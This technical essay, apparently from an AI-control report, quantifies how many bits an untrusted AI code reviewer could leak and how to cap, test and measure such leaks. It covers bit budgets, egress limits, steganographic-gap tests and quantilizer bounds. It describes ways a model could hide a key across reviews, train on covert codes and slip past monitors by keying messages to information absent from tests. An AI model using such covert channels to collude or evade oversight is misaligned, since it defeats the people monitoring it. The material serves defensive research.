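A review with only a verdict, a severity and a file number carries 10.6 bits, far too few for a 64-bit key. But the model reviews more than one change. Over n reviews it can produce $1{,}500^n$ different sequences, so the options multiply and the bits add:

$$\log_2 1{,}500^n = n \log_2 1{,}500 \approx 10.6\,n$$

A thousand reviews can therefore carry about 10,600 bits. The model could split a key across several reviews, sending a 64-bit key in 7 reviews or a 256-bit key in 25.

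The model can spread the pieces across reviews without a memory, because anything that differs between reviews, such as the date or the change under review, can determine which piece it sends. Even if each piece is chosen at random from the seven, an accomplice would have all of them after about 18 reviews on average.

### Repeated observations of a fixed secret

Over repeated use, a leak can grow much more slowly if nobody is sending information on purpose. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (Wu, Wagner and Suh, 2020) distinguishes covert channels, in which a sender deliberately encodes a message, from side channels, in which an observer only watches. In its main example, an eavesdropper times a server's decryption of messages to try to work out its private key. Because the server isn't designed to send the key, it doesn't select a new piece to reveal each time.

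Many servers defend against this with blinding, which mixes a fresh random number into each decryption so that the time no longer depends on the message in a way an attacker can exploit. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved limits on the min-entropy leakage that remains. A simple count shows why it grows slowly. Suppose each observation has k possible values and comes independently from the same distribution, which depends only on the secret. The order of the observations then contains nothing about the secret, and only the tally matters, meaning how often each value occurred. The number of possible tallies of n observations limits the leakage:

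$$L \le \log_2 \binom{n+k-1}{k-1}$$

| Possible values | Observations | Limit if a sender chooses each value | Limit for independent repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,585 bits | 18.9 bits |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1.6 million bits | 38.9 bits |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 10,600 bits | 2,420 bits |
| 1,500 | 1,000,000 | 10.6 million bits | 16,200 bits |

When each observation has two possible values, doubling the number of observations raises the limit by one bit. The actual maximum is lower than this limit because random variation makes neighbouring tallies hard to tell apart. By the min-entropy capacity formula, 1,000 yes-or-no observations leak at most about 5.3 bits. With 1,500 possible values, the limit starts to grow this slowly only after many thousands of observations.

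Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, found that blinding slows the leak but that repeated measurements still eventually reveal the complete information. The tally limit stops ruling out a full leak of a four-digit PIN after 9,999 yes-or-no observations, and of a 256-bit key after about $2^{256}$.

An untrusted model rarely meets the conditions for slow growth, which are exactly the same input on every run, no memory, and random sampling that it can't influence. If software runs the reviewer 100 times on one change under those conditions and shows the engineer all 100 verdicts, they carry at most 12.3 bits about the secret, rather than 158. If the software shows only the most common verdict, the limit is 1.58 bits. Including a date or a run number in the prompt would raise the limit for all 100 verdicts back to 158 bits. Reviews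 of different changes always have different inputs, so a defender has to add up the full count for those.

### Fast and slow interactive systems

In many deployments the receiver also acts, by asking questions or by changing what the model may do next. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) studies systems in which two users, Alice and Bob, each send an input and receive an output at every step. Alice knows a secret that Bob wants to learn, and both can base each input on everything they have seen so far. The system itself is deterministic and has a finite number of internal states.

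Mestel proved that counting still gives the min-entropy capacity over n steps. For each plan Bob could follow, we count the different histories he might see depending on what Alice does. The capacity is the logarithm of the largest count. Bob gains nothing by choosing moves at random.

As n grows, this capacity either grows in proportion to n or grows no faster than a fixed multiple of $\log n$. Intermediate growth, such as $\sqrt{n}$, is impossible. An efficient algorithm can tell which case applies to a given system and, in the second case, find the multiple.

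A relay that passes Alice's messages to Bob is fast, since Alice can send a new bit at every step. Mestel's slow example is a scheduler that shares a resource between the two users. Bob has priority until Alice asks for the resource. Alice then keeps it for as long as she uses it without a break, after which Bob has priority permanently. Alice can choose only when to start and stop, which allows about $n^2/2$ histories, or roughly $2\log_2 n$ bits. For 1,000 steps, $n^2/2$ histories can carry 18.9 bits.

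Mestel interprets fast leaks as dangerous and slow ones as safe, because a slow leak gives an attacker at most a polynomial advantage over trying every key. In 1,000 steps, the scheduler could make a 64-bit key half a million times easier to guess, but about 37 trillion candidates would remain. A leak of that size would expose a PIN, and Mestel accepts that "safe" is the wrong word for some situations.

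In an AI system, the untrusted model is Alice, the overseer is Bob, and the trusted software is the system between them. The software has to be finite and deterministic, but the model can be random and arbitrarily complicated, because the theorem allows Alice any strategy. If the software makes random choices, the general problem is open, though a defender can treat those choices as if the model controlled them, which gives a figure that may be too high.

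A deployment is fast if the model can make a choice the overseer sees and then return to a point where it can make the same choice again. The code reviewer does this with every new change. To make the deployment slow, the designer must make each visible choice permanently use something up. Suppose the software hides everything about the reviews except alarms, and takes the model out of service after one alarm. Over 1,000 changes there are 1,001 possible histories, or 10 bits. If the model may raise up to three alarms, there are about 167 million possible histories, or 27.3 bits. Limiting alarms this way suits a monitor for rare disasters but not a reviewer that should find faults every day.

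The classification doesn't show how many bits leak in a given number of steps, so it can mislead over a short deployment. A system that leaks one bit every 1,000 steps is fast by Mestel's definition, but it leaks only 10 bits in 10,000 steps, while the scheduler could leak 25.6. When the length of a deployment is known, the exact count for that number of steps is more useful. Mestel describes a way to calculate this count, but the calculation can be slow for complicated systems.

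### Why the questions matter

The overseer's own moves don't add to Mestel's count. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible histories whatever the overseer asks, even if each question depends on earlier answers. The questions do determine what those bits are about.

The engineer can find the flaw among 50 files with six answers by asking whether it is in files 1 to 25 and then continuing to halve the range. An engineer who has already cleared 40 of the files needs only four answers. A reviewer that had to send its bits unprompted would have no record of which files the engineer had cleared, and would need an agreed code to convey anything so specific.

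An accomplice with the same freedom can get a whole 64-bit key by putting 64 yes-or-no questions to a model that has read it. The questions therefore have to come from trusted people or software. Even then, the model can give false answers, and six of them can send the engineer to whichever file the model selects.

### Ten answers from a stronger model

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how much a weak model can learn from a strong one through ten yes-or-no answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 first tries to solve a problem. It then writes ten questions about its own attempt, such as whether it applied a tax rate to the right items. Claude Opus 4.5 answers each with yes or no, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the answers, 10 bits in total, have to leave the computer that runs Opus, because a copy of Haiku with the same settings can reproduce the questions.

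Of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved, Haiku then solved 23 to 72% on the five easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on the three harder ones.

Those figures don't show how much the ten bits helped, because writing questions and revising also gives Haiku more time to think. In the control runs, Haiku answered its own questions, so nothing passed from Opus. The last column is for runs in which Opus also wrote the questions.

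| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
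| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

On most of these benchmarks Haiku did nearly as well without Opus, and on AIME and algebra it did better. The 72% comes from a set of 12 problems. Over all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 107 by answering its own questions and about 118 with Opus's answers, so the ten bits added roughly 11 correct answers, or two percentage points.

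Even that may be an overestimate, because the paper contradicts itself on whether Opus could see the correct answers in these runs. In a variant where Opus had to rely on its own solution and a judge could end the questioning early, Haiku recovered 22.0% of a wider set of problems using Opus's answers and 21.9% using its own.

The runs in which Opus also wrote the questions did better, recovering about 141 problems, but more than 10 bits may have passed because the questions themselves can carry information. For example, a question about whether the program handles an empty list can give Haiku a hint even before it is answered. This is another reason for a defender not to let the untrusted model write the questions.

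The transcripts suggest that Haiku's questions were the weak point. In 31% of the recovered problems, every answer was "yes", so Opus corrected nothing. In another 37%, most answers were "yes" but one or two exposed a mistake, such as a misreading of "10 times more than". When the method failed, Haiku had often checked every step of a solution whose starting point was wrong. On programming problems, it had often asked about type hints instead of the bug. Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small and inconsistent gains.

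Haiku could have learned much more from the same ten bits by asking better questions. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten questions that keep halving the range would identify it exactly. If Opus answered honestly, Haiku could then have recovered the answer to every problem Opus had solved, instead of 6.9% of them. Halving would also find the first five decimals of √17 in 17 questions, although Rinberg and colleagues write that no sequence of yes-or-no questions would help a small model find them. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what ten bits could do for a skilled questioner, or for two models that had agreed on a code.

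### Keeping a running total

A defender who can't stop every leak can limit the total. Doychev (2016), in *Tools for the Evaluation and Choice of Countermeasures against Side-Channel Attacks*, found cases where a countermeasure that leaks a little is better than one that leaks nothing, because it runs faster without giving up security. For an AI reviewer, this means setting a budget of B bits and having trusted software count the bits used.

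Before each output, the software adds the logarithm of the number of outputs the format allows, and it stops the exchange if the total would exceed B. The model can then produce at most $2^B$ complete histories, even if its earlier outputs affect which format comes next. To see why, give each history the weight

$$\frac{1}{N_1} \times \frac{1}{N_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{N_n}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of outputs allowed at step i. The weights of all histories add up to 1, as if the model had picked every output at random, and none is smaller than $2^{-B}$. There can't be more than $2^B$ of them. As with free bits, the total for one finished run would not give this guarantee.

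How large B can be depends on the secret. If an attacker can test guesses offline, a defender might want a 256-bit key to stay as hard to guess as a random 128-bit one, which leaves a budget of 128 bits. That allows 12 reviews with a verdict, severity and file number, or 80 with the verdict alone. Even one review with a free comment would exceed the budget if the defender counts the comment at its ceiling of 3,520 bits. It is much easier to keep the key out of the files the reviewer reads.

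Replacing a secret with an unrelated one restarts the count of leaked bits, so an organisation that changes its key after every 12 reviews can count each key's leaks separately. Backes and Köpf point out that how often a system reuses a session key may limit the number of measurements an attacker can use. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes what happens when keys are related. Researchers had discovered that some cryptographic keys in use shared prime numbers, so a leak about one key could also reveal something about another. The min-entropy capacity limits this collateral leak too, but the organisation has to add it to the same total.

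Restarting the model, clearing its memory or installing a new version doesn't reset the bit count, because the receiver still has the bits it already received. Some secrets, such as a customer's medical history, can't be replaced and stay sensitive for decades, so the count for them has to continue just as long.

Copies of a model need a shared bit budget if they know the same secret and their outputs can reach the same people. If a hundred copies review 12 changes each, the budget has to cover all 1,200 reviews. The copies can divide up the secret without communicating, since each can choose which piece to send based on the change it is reviewing. Separate budgets are safe only for separate secrets, or for receivers who will never share what they receive.

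When the budget runs out, the software can send every further change to an engineer with the standard "escalate" review, which adds no bits. The organisation can then replace the secret, narrow the format or accept more risk. It should make that decision slowly, because a model could make the stoppage as inconvenient as possible to get a larger budget. Counting the same number of bits for every review at least prevents the model from using up the budget early.

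### A terabyte and a key

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. That is about 31 billion times as long as a 256-bit key.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes or no a day | 0.000012 | 256 days | 22 billion years |
| Three short fields every ten minutes | 0.018 | 4.2 hours | 14 million years |
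| Full review with comment every ten minutes | 5.9 | One review | 43,000 years |
| The Orange Book's threshold for "high" | 100 | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| Ten billion tokens a day, with replay (0.088 bits each) | 10,000 | 0.03 seconds | 25 years |
| Ten billion tokens a day, without replay (17.6 bits each) | 2 million | 0.0001 seconds | 45 days |
| A gigabit network link | 1 billion | Under a microsecond | 2.2 hours |

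The two rows for ten billion tokens describe a tampered server at a large AI service. The key is unprotected in every row with a useful amount of text.

AI companies therefore use egress limiting, which restricts how many bits can leave a data centre, mainly to protect model weights. If only 10 gigabytes leave, an intruder can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in or disguised the data. Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, cite Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of its AI Safety Level 3 protections as an example, along with a 2024 report on securing model weights from the research organisation RAND.

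Customers also need their answers, so the limit can't be lower than the honest traffic. Compressing that traffic allows a tighter limit. Rinberg and colleagues losslessly compressed chatbot text to 1.37 bits per token, using a language model with small add-ons that were each trained on one kind of conversation. At that rate, ten billion tokens a day fit into 1.7 gigabytes instead of 22. If the limit were set at exactly that level, an intruder who used all of it would need 19 months instead of 45 days to extract a terabyte. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so the intruder gains less from compression.

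The paper also proposes a layered design, in which the strongest model has the tightest limit and answers only yes or no, while a weaker gateway model writes the full reply for the user. Questions can reach the strongest model through a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction, so their length doesn't count against the limit. Judging by the ten-answer experiment, users of such a system would currently get little more than the gateway model could give them alone.

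## Testing how much information passes

Testing gives a lower bound on leakage, to go with the upper bound from counting the possible outputs. In a test, an observer sees the outputs and tries to guess the secret. Whatever it learns about the secret must have passed through the outputs. Bhardwaj and colleagues' observer learned 1.95 bits about a PIN, so at least that much leaked.

A test that finds no leak doesn't lower the upper limit on how much information can pass. Suppose a tester collects thousands of the code reviewer's verdicts and finds that they don't help a guesser find a password. Each verdict can still carry 1.58 bits, because an accomplice who knows how the reviewer encodes information might recover the password from the same verdicts. The reviewer might also leak only when it sees a file that the test didn't include, or stop leaking when it detects the test.

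Romanelli and Palamidessi (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, put the floor in terms of gain functions. If a guessing rule f earns an expected gain of V(f), then

$$V(f) \le V_g(X \mid Y)$$

because the right-hand side is the gain of the best possible rule. The tester has to measure V(f) on fresh runs, since a rule can simply memorise the runs that produced it. By their bound, about 27,000 fresh runs are enough to measure any rule's success rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many outputs the system has. Showing that no better rule exists is much harder.

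A defender who runs the model can sometimes avoid guessing altogether. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) studies a text generator whose secret is equally likely to be any of m values. It calculates how probable each value is after every session and estimates the leak as

$$I(X;Y) = \log_2 m - \text{average remaining entropy}$$

The only error in this estimate comes from averaging over a limited number of sessions. The organisation in the running example could do the same, because its software has the reviewer's token probabilities. It could put one of four passwords in the files, sample a comment, and compute how likely that comment would have been with each password. If 1.9 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty about the password remain on average, the comments leak 0.1 bits. This result applies even to readers who know the reviewer's code, but only for the passwords and files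 tested.

### Estimating leakage from samples

When the probabilities are unavailable, a tester can run the system many times on known secrets and record each output. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) uses such records to estimate the Bayes risk, which is the error rate of the best possible guesser who gets one try. Subtracting this risk from 1 gives $V(X \mid Y)$, from which the tester can calculate min-entropy leakage.

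Two older tools, LeakWatch and leakiEst, count how often each secret produces each output. A guesser based on these counts picks the secret that most often came with the output it sees. If it has never seen the output before, it can only pick the likeliest secret overall. With N equally likely outputs and n runs, its success rate is roughly

$$(1-q)\,V(X \mid Y) + q\,V(X), \qquad q = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^n$$

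where q is the chance that an output is new. For the 1,500 possible combinations of verdict, severity and file number, q is 37% after 1,500 runs and 0.7% after 7,500. For comments with 100 bits of entropy, q is still practically 100% after a billion runs, so the guesser finds no leak even if every comment contains a password.

Cherubin and colleagues tested this on artificial systems with 100 secrets. The best guesser was right 63.6% of the time, which is a leak of about 6 bits. The table shows how many runs each method needed to get within 10% of the true error rate.

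| Possible outputs | Counting frequencies | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,679 | 2,505 |
| 10,000 | 85,912 | 11,197 |
| 100,000 | More than 500,000 | 2,967 |

A nearest-neighbour guesser looks up the most similar outputs in its records and picks the secret that most of them share. This works well only when similar outputs tend to come from the same secret, as with response times. In a system that Cherubin and colleagues built so that neighbouring outputs always came from different secrets, counting needed 22,908 runs and the nearest-neighbour methods needed 29,863 or more. A hidden code in text could easily resemble this system, because changing one word can change the message. No method is best for every system, so Cherubin and colleagues' tool, F-BLEAU, tries several and uses whichever settles fastest.

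Romanelli and Palamidessi extended the approach to other gain functions. If naming file 12 would earn 5 in a recorded run and naming file 13 would earn 1, they put five copies of that run labelled "12" and one labelled "13" into the training data, then train an ordinary classifier. For negative gains they add a constant to the whole table, which preserves the additive leakage but not the ratio. For 1,500 outputs and 50 possible guesses, their general guarantee of finding a nearly optimal rule requires about 118 million runs to get within one percentage point with 99% confidence. They point out that the bound is loose and that their experiments did much better.

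Estimating capacity from samples is harder still, because capacity covers every possible secret, including rare ones that the sample may miss. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proves that no number of samples is enough unless the tester knows a minimum probability θ for every secret that can occur. Even then, according to the paper's proof, the number of samples has to grow at least in proportion to

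$$\frac{N}{\theta \log N}$$

A tester who only wants to avoid underestimating the leak needs far fewer samples, and that number doesn't depend on N, but the estimate may be useless. If there are five possible secrets and no comment ever repeats, each comment appears to identify its secret, so the estimate is 2.32 bits, the maximum. For the same system, using a guesser that counts frequencies and testing it on fresh comments would give an estimate of zero. The paper recommends building systems simple enough to analyse, which also supports using a short list of permitted outputs.

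### Information that only some readers can use

Another way to measure a leak is by how much a predictor improves when it is given the output. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (2024) notes that this improvement equals the mutual information if the predictor is the best possible one and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. Real readers are more limited. For example, an encrypted comment may contain a whole password but be useless to anyone without the key.

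V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the best possible predictor with the best one in a chosen family $\mathcal V$ of readers. Let X be the fact a reader wants to know, Y the message and B the background it already has. If $d(X \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that reader d gives to the true answer, then

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Y \to X \mid B) = \min_{d \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E[-\log_2 d(X \mid B)] \;-\; \min_{d \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E[-\log_2 d(X \mid B, Y)]$$

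The family has to include readers that ignore the message, so the result is never negative.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, replace the logarithmic score with any gain function, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$I^g_{\mathcal V} = \max_{d \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E[g(d(B,Y), X)] - \max_{d \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E[g(d(B), X)]$$

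If the family contained every possible reader, this would be the additive g-leakage. They then compare a suspected reader, which may know a hidden code, with a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't. The steganographic gap is the difference in what the message is worth to them, and the normalised gap is the share of the suspected reader's benefit that the trusted reader misses:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{suspected}} - I_{\text{trusted}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{trusted}}}{I_{\text{suspected}}}$$

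Suppose the question is whether the flaw is in files 1 to 25, and yes and no are equally likely. The comment openly suggests an answer that is right 70% of the time. Its choice between "fix" and "repair" gives the correct answer to anyone who knows which word means yes.

| Reader | Correct without the comment | Correct with it | Benefit | V-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | 50% | 100% | 50 points | 1 bit |
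| Doesn't know it | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 0.12 bits |

The gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.6. The mutual information is 1 bit in both rows, because it doesn't depend on who is reading.

This comparison needs no sample of innocent text, which is its main advantage over the classical tests for hidden messages. It can reveal even a perfectly disguised message, as long as the message changes what the suspected reader does. A single important bit can produce a much larger gap than thousands of irrelevant bits, which may produce none.

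### Experiments with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues planted codes in models' reasoning and checked whether the gap was as expected. In most of these tests, the model that wrote the reasoning was also the suspected reader.

The first test used an artificial case, in which Qwen2.5-14B reasoned through maths problems, general questions and sequences of coin flips. The suspected reader received the original reasoning, while the trusted reader received a copy with some of the words scrambled by a simple cipher. When the trusted reader was the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no scrambling to 1 with every word scrambled. A weaker trusted reader produced negative gaps at low levels of scrambling, because the reasoning helped it more than it helped the suspected reader.

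A more realistic test used small models trained to track coin flips. One model used plain language, one used two private codewords, and one used those two plus two more.

| Suspected reader | Trusted reader | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | Plain language | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | Plain language | 0.70 |

When the suspected and trusted readers were the same model, the gap was close to zero. The trusted reader didn't know two of the codewords both when the gap was 0.29 and when it was 0.70, so the number of unknown codewords doesn't predict the gap. A defender has to measure what the trusted reader can work out.

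A more capable trusted reader may do worse. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in cipher. The reasoning described a program with a hidden trigger, which the readers had to find. The gap grew with training, but it was smaller for trusted readers based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share habits that help with decoding, or that the newer models' safeguards may interfere.

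The researchers made the trusted reader keep reasoning about the two-codeword traces until it had used a set number of tokens. As they raised that number, the gap shrank and the reader more often worked out what the codewords meant.

They also trained a small model to paraphrase the four-codeword traces, rewarding it for a small gap and penalising it if the suspected reader's answer changed. The paraphraser almost eliminated the gap by making the reasoning clearer to the trusted reader, while an otherwise similar one trained without the reward for a small gap did not. This helps an overseer who needs to understand the text, but it doesn't stop a leak, because the rewritten text still contains the information and more people can now read it.

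The loan experiment tested a code that anyone could read. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise loan applications and then predict the decision from its own summary. In the training data, the applicant's nationality determined the decision, but the model was penalised for mentioning it. A rule based on income and expenses was right only 70% of the time. The model reached about 90% because its summaries were positive in tone for one nationality and negative for the other.

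The trusted reader, the same model before this training, predicted the decision from the summary just as well, at 88%. The summary improved its accuracy by about 22 points and the trained model's by 11, so the normalised gap was −1. Neither model could infer the applicant's nationality from the summary. By this definition, the tone was a code but not a hidden one. In earlier work with the same kind of task, further training eventually replaced the public code with a private one.

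### Paraphrasing as a test for hidden codes

Anthropic has used paraphrasing to check for hidden codes in a model's reasoning. Its researchers paraphrase the reasoning, train one copy of an earlier model on the original text and another on the paraphrases, and compare the two. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the original wording may have carried useful information that the paraphrases lost.

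Anwar and colleagues argue that performance after paraphrasing is hard to interpret. Equal performance might mean that there was no code or that the code survived, and a drop might mean that paraphrasing removed a code or damaged the honest content. To test this, they trained a model to hide loan decisions in its summaries using six different codes, and to decode them. It decoded all six perfectly when the summaries had not been paraphrased.

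| What carried the code | Accuracy after a light paraphrase | Accuracy after a heavy paraphrase | Gap before paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of headings | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Style of lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| Choice between two words | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

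The light paraphrase fully disrupted only one code. The heavy paraphrase disrupted all four codes that depended on layout or wording, but it damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, for example by changing annual expenses into monthly ones. Neither paraphrase had much effect on the two codes that depended on meaning.

The gap was positive for all six codes, but its size was sometimes misleading. With the heading code, the trusted reader scored only 48% because the style of the summaries was unfamiliar. When it rewrote them in its own style first, it scored 65%, which removed about a third of the gap. The heavy paraphrase pushed the gap for the two-word code down to −32 points, but this didn't prove that the information was gone. The suspected reader was now right only 38% of the time, so reversing all its answers would have made it right 62% of the time.

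Detecting the codes was also easier in this experiment than it would be in practice, because the researchers had planted them, had a model that could read them, and knew what to ask. Codes that emerge in training may be messier, and paraphrasing may remove them more easily.

### Conditions and blind spots

The method works only if the defender can intercept the message and show it to both readers, safely observe what each reader does with it, and see the effects during the test. Written reasoning usually meets these requirements, but a message telling a model to act next month would not.

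The defender also needs access to the suspected reader or a good substitute. For the code reviewer, a second copy of the model could serve as the substitute, but a human accomplice outside the organisation would not agree to be tested. A model used in the test might deliberately do badly to make the gap between it and the trusted reader look small. Anwar and colleagues think deliberate underperformance is harder here than in ordinary tests because the model has to match the trusted reader's performance, and the defender can hide which trusted reader it is using or use several.

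The gap also depends on the question. In one test, a cipher scrambled the words of some reasoning but left the numbers alone. The gap was close to zero when the readers were asked for the answer to a maths problem, but large when they were asked whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated. Weak prompts can also distort the gap, making it look too large if they lead us to underestimate the trusted reader and too small if they lead us to underestimate the suspected reader.

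Anwar and colleagues also prove that some blind spots remain even with perfect measurements. One proof uses a single hidden bit. Let X be the answer the defender asks about and W a fair coin flip that the test leaves out, such as a setting that exists only on the production server. The sender encrypts

$$S = X \oplus W$$

which equals X if W is 0 and the opposite of X if W is 1. In the test, the suspected reader can decrypt S but doesn't know W, so S is no better than a coin flip and the gap is zero. On the production server, the reader knows W and recovers X every time. If the trusted reader can only guess, the gap is then 50 points.

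Another proof shows that for any finite list of questions, some message has a gap of zero on all of them and a positive gap on a question outside the list. The sender only has to hide a bit unrelated to everything on the list. Adding questions can catch more of these messages, but never all of them as long as the list is finite. Counting outputs avoids both problems because the count doesn't depend on the question or on what the receiver learns later.

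A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone hid a message. In an example with no hidden code, a reader that can interpret a noisy measurement is right 69% of the time, while one that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time. The 19-point gap reflects only a difference in ability. If the gap persists with several capable trusted readers, a hidden code becomes a more likely explanation.

### Testing the sender and the receiver separately

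Many experiments on hidden communication ask one model to hide a message and another to recover it, then report how often the recovered message is correct. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* that this score can be too high or too low. They collected 7,200 texts in which three models had tried to hide short messages, and used ordinary software to check whether each text contained its message.

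In 168 texts, the software could reconstruct the message but the receiving model couldn't. These count as failures in an end-to-end test, although the information had passed. Altogether, 706 texts contained the message in patterns that the instructions hadn't specified, and 675 of those texts came from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers found some of these patterns only by examining the texts, so their software may have missed other messages. To check for coincidental matches, they searched 1,500 texts for unrelated messages and found none.

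Correct answers can also be misleading. The researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still returned the original message 44 times and the altered one only four times. Its answers didn't always match the text, so a tester who credits every correct answer to the channel may overstate the leak. A fair measurement has to subtract what the receiver could have guessed without the text.

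The number of messages recovered depends heavily on the receiving model and its instructions. From the same 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. On another set of 72 texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered five messages with the original instructions and 57 after Tailor and colleagues told it where to look. A defender who had tested only with the original instructions would have concluded that very little was getting through.

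## Judging whether a small count limits collusion

Collusion means two or more AI components acting together against their overseer's interests. The code reviewer might pass a password to an outside accomplice, or two copies of it might both approve the same flawed change. A format with only 1,500 possible outputs protects strongly against the leak but hardly at all against the bad approvals.

### Harm from the worst possible output

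Let $h(x,y)$ be the harm that follows when the situation is x and the reviewer sends output y, with no negative values. The situation includes everything the reviewer might exploit, such as the password or the location of a flaw. A malicious reviewer picks the worst output for each situation. The largest of N non-negative numbers is never more than their sum, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_y h(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_y h(x,y)\Big] = N \times \mathbb E\Big[\tfrac1N \sum_y h(x,y)\Big]$$

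The last expectation is the average harm if software ignored the reviewer and picked one of the N outputs uniformly at random. A malicious reviewer can therefore do at most N times as much harm as a random one. This bound limits what a sender gains by choosing the worst message for a receiver whose responses are already fixed, whereas the $2^k$ theorem limits what a receiver gains by choosing the best response to a message.

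If the harm either happens or doesn't, the sum is the number of outputs that would cause it. The bound is then the average number of harmful outputs on the list, and it is useful only if the list usually contains none.

Suppose the reviewer wants to send an accomplice a random 40-bit password, and the accomplice gets one guess. A random review leads to the right guess with probability $2^{-40}$, or about one in 1.1 trillion. With 1,500 possible reviews, the chance of success is at most

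$$1{,}500 \times 2^{-40} \approx 1.4 \text{ in a billion}$$

No secret code can improve on this, because any code covers at most 1,500 of the 1.1 trillion possible passwords. But if earlier leaks have revealed 30 of the 40 bits, a random review has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding. Multiplying that by 1,500 gives an upper bound above 1, which doesn't limit the probability of success.

If a reviewer can only approve or reject a change that contains a serious flaw, a random verdict lets the flaw through half the time. There are two possible outputs, so the bound on the probability that the flaw gets through is 2 × ½, or 1. That bound is correct, since a malicious reviewer can approve every bad change, but it doesn't limit collusion.

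Changing the number of outputs doesn't lower the bound. In the 502-output format, where only one output is an approval, a random output has a 1 in 502 chance of merging the change. Multiplying that chance by 502 gives 1 again, because the list still contains one harmful output. To lower the bound, the organisation has to change what an approval does.

### Better baselines

A uniformly random verdict is a poor baseline because it is often harmful. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers apply the same kind of bound to a safer baseline. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the problem she was addressing. A program that maximises a stated goal can find solutions its operators never wanted. For example, a program told to make money on the stock market might do so even if that causes a crash.

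A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by the stated goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any harm with no negative values,

$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[h] \;\le\; \frac1q\, \mathbb E_{\text{base}}[h]$$

With q = 1/N, this is the same factor of N. If people cause an accident once in 100,000 actions, a quantilizer that picks from the best 1% of those actions causes one at most once in 1,000.

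People are a reasonable base because their everyday mistakes are familiar. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) argues that someone who writes down a goal may forget some possible failures, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls quantilization more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

A code-review system could limit an untrusted reviewer to 3 bits by having a trusted model write eight complete reviews of a change and letting the untrusted reviewer only pick one. If each draft has a 1% chance of approving a particular bad change, the chance that the untrusted reviewer has an approval to pick is at most 8%. This limits harmful verdicts, but the untrusted reviewer can't report a flaw that none of the drafts mentions, and finding such flaws is the main reason to use that reviewer.

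*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the factor of N for a problem in statistics. Analysts often set some data aside to check their findings. If they choose the next analysis after seeing the results of one check, their choice depends on the data, which may then seem to confirm something false.

Suppose the data have at most a probability β of misleading any given analysis chosen in advance. If earlier results can lead to N different analyses, the probability that the data mislead the chosen one is at most Nβ, because they would have to mislead at least one of the N. If β is one in a million, ten yes-or-no results allow 1,024 analyses and raise the maximum risk to about 0.1%. The earlier results correspond to the untrusted reviewer, because they depend on hidden data and determine what happens next. Nobody in this example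 intends harm, but the bound would still hold if someone did.

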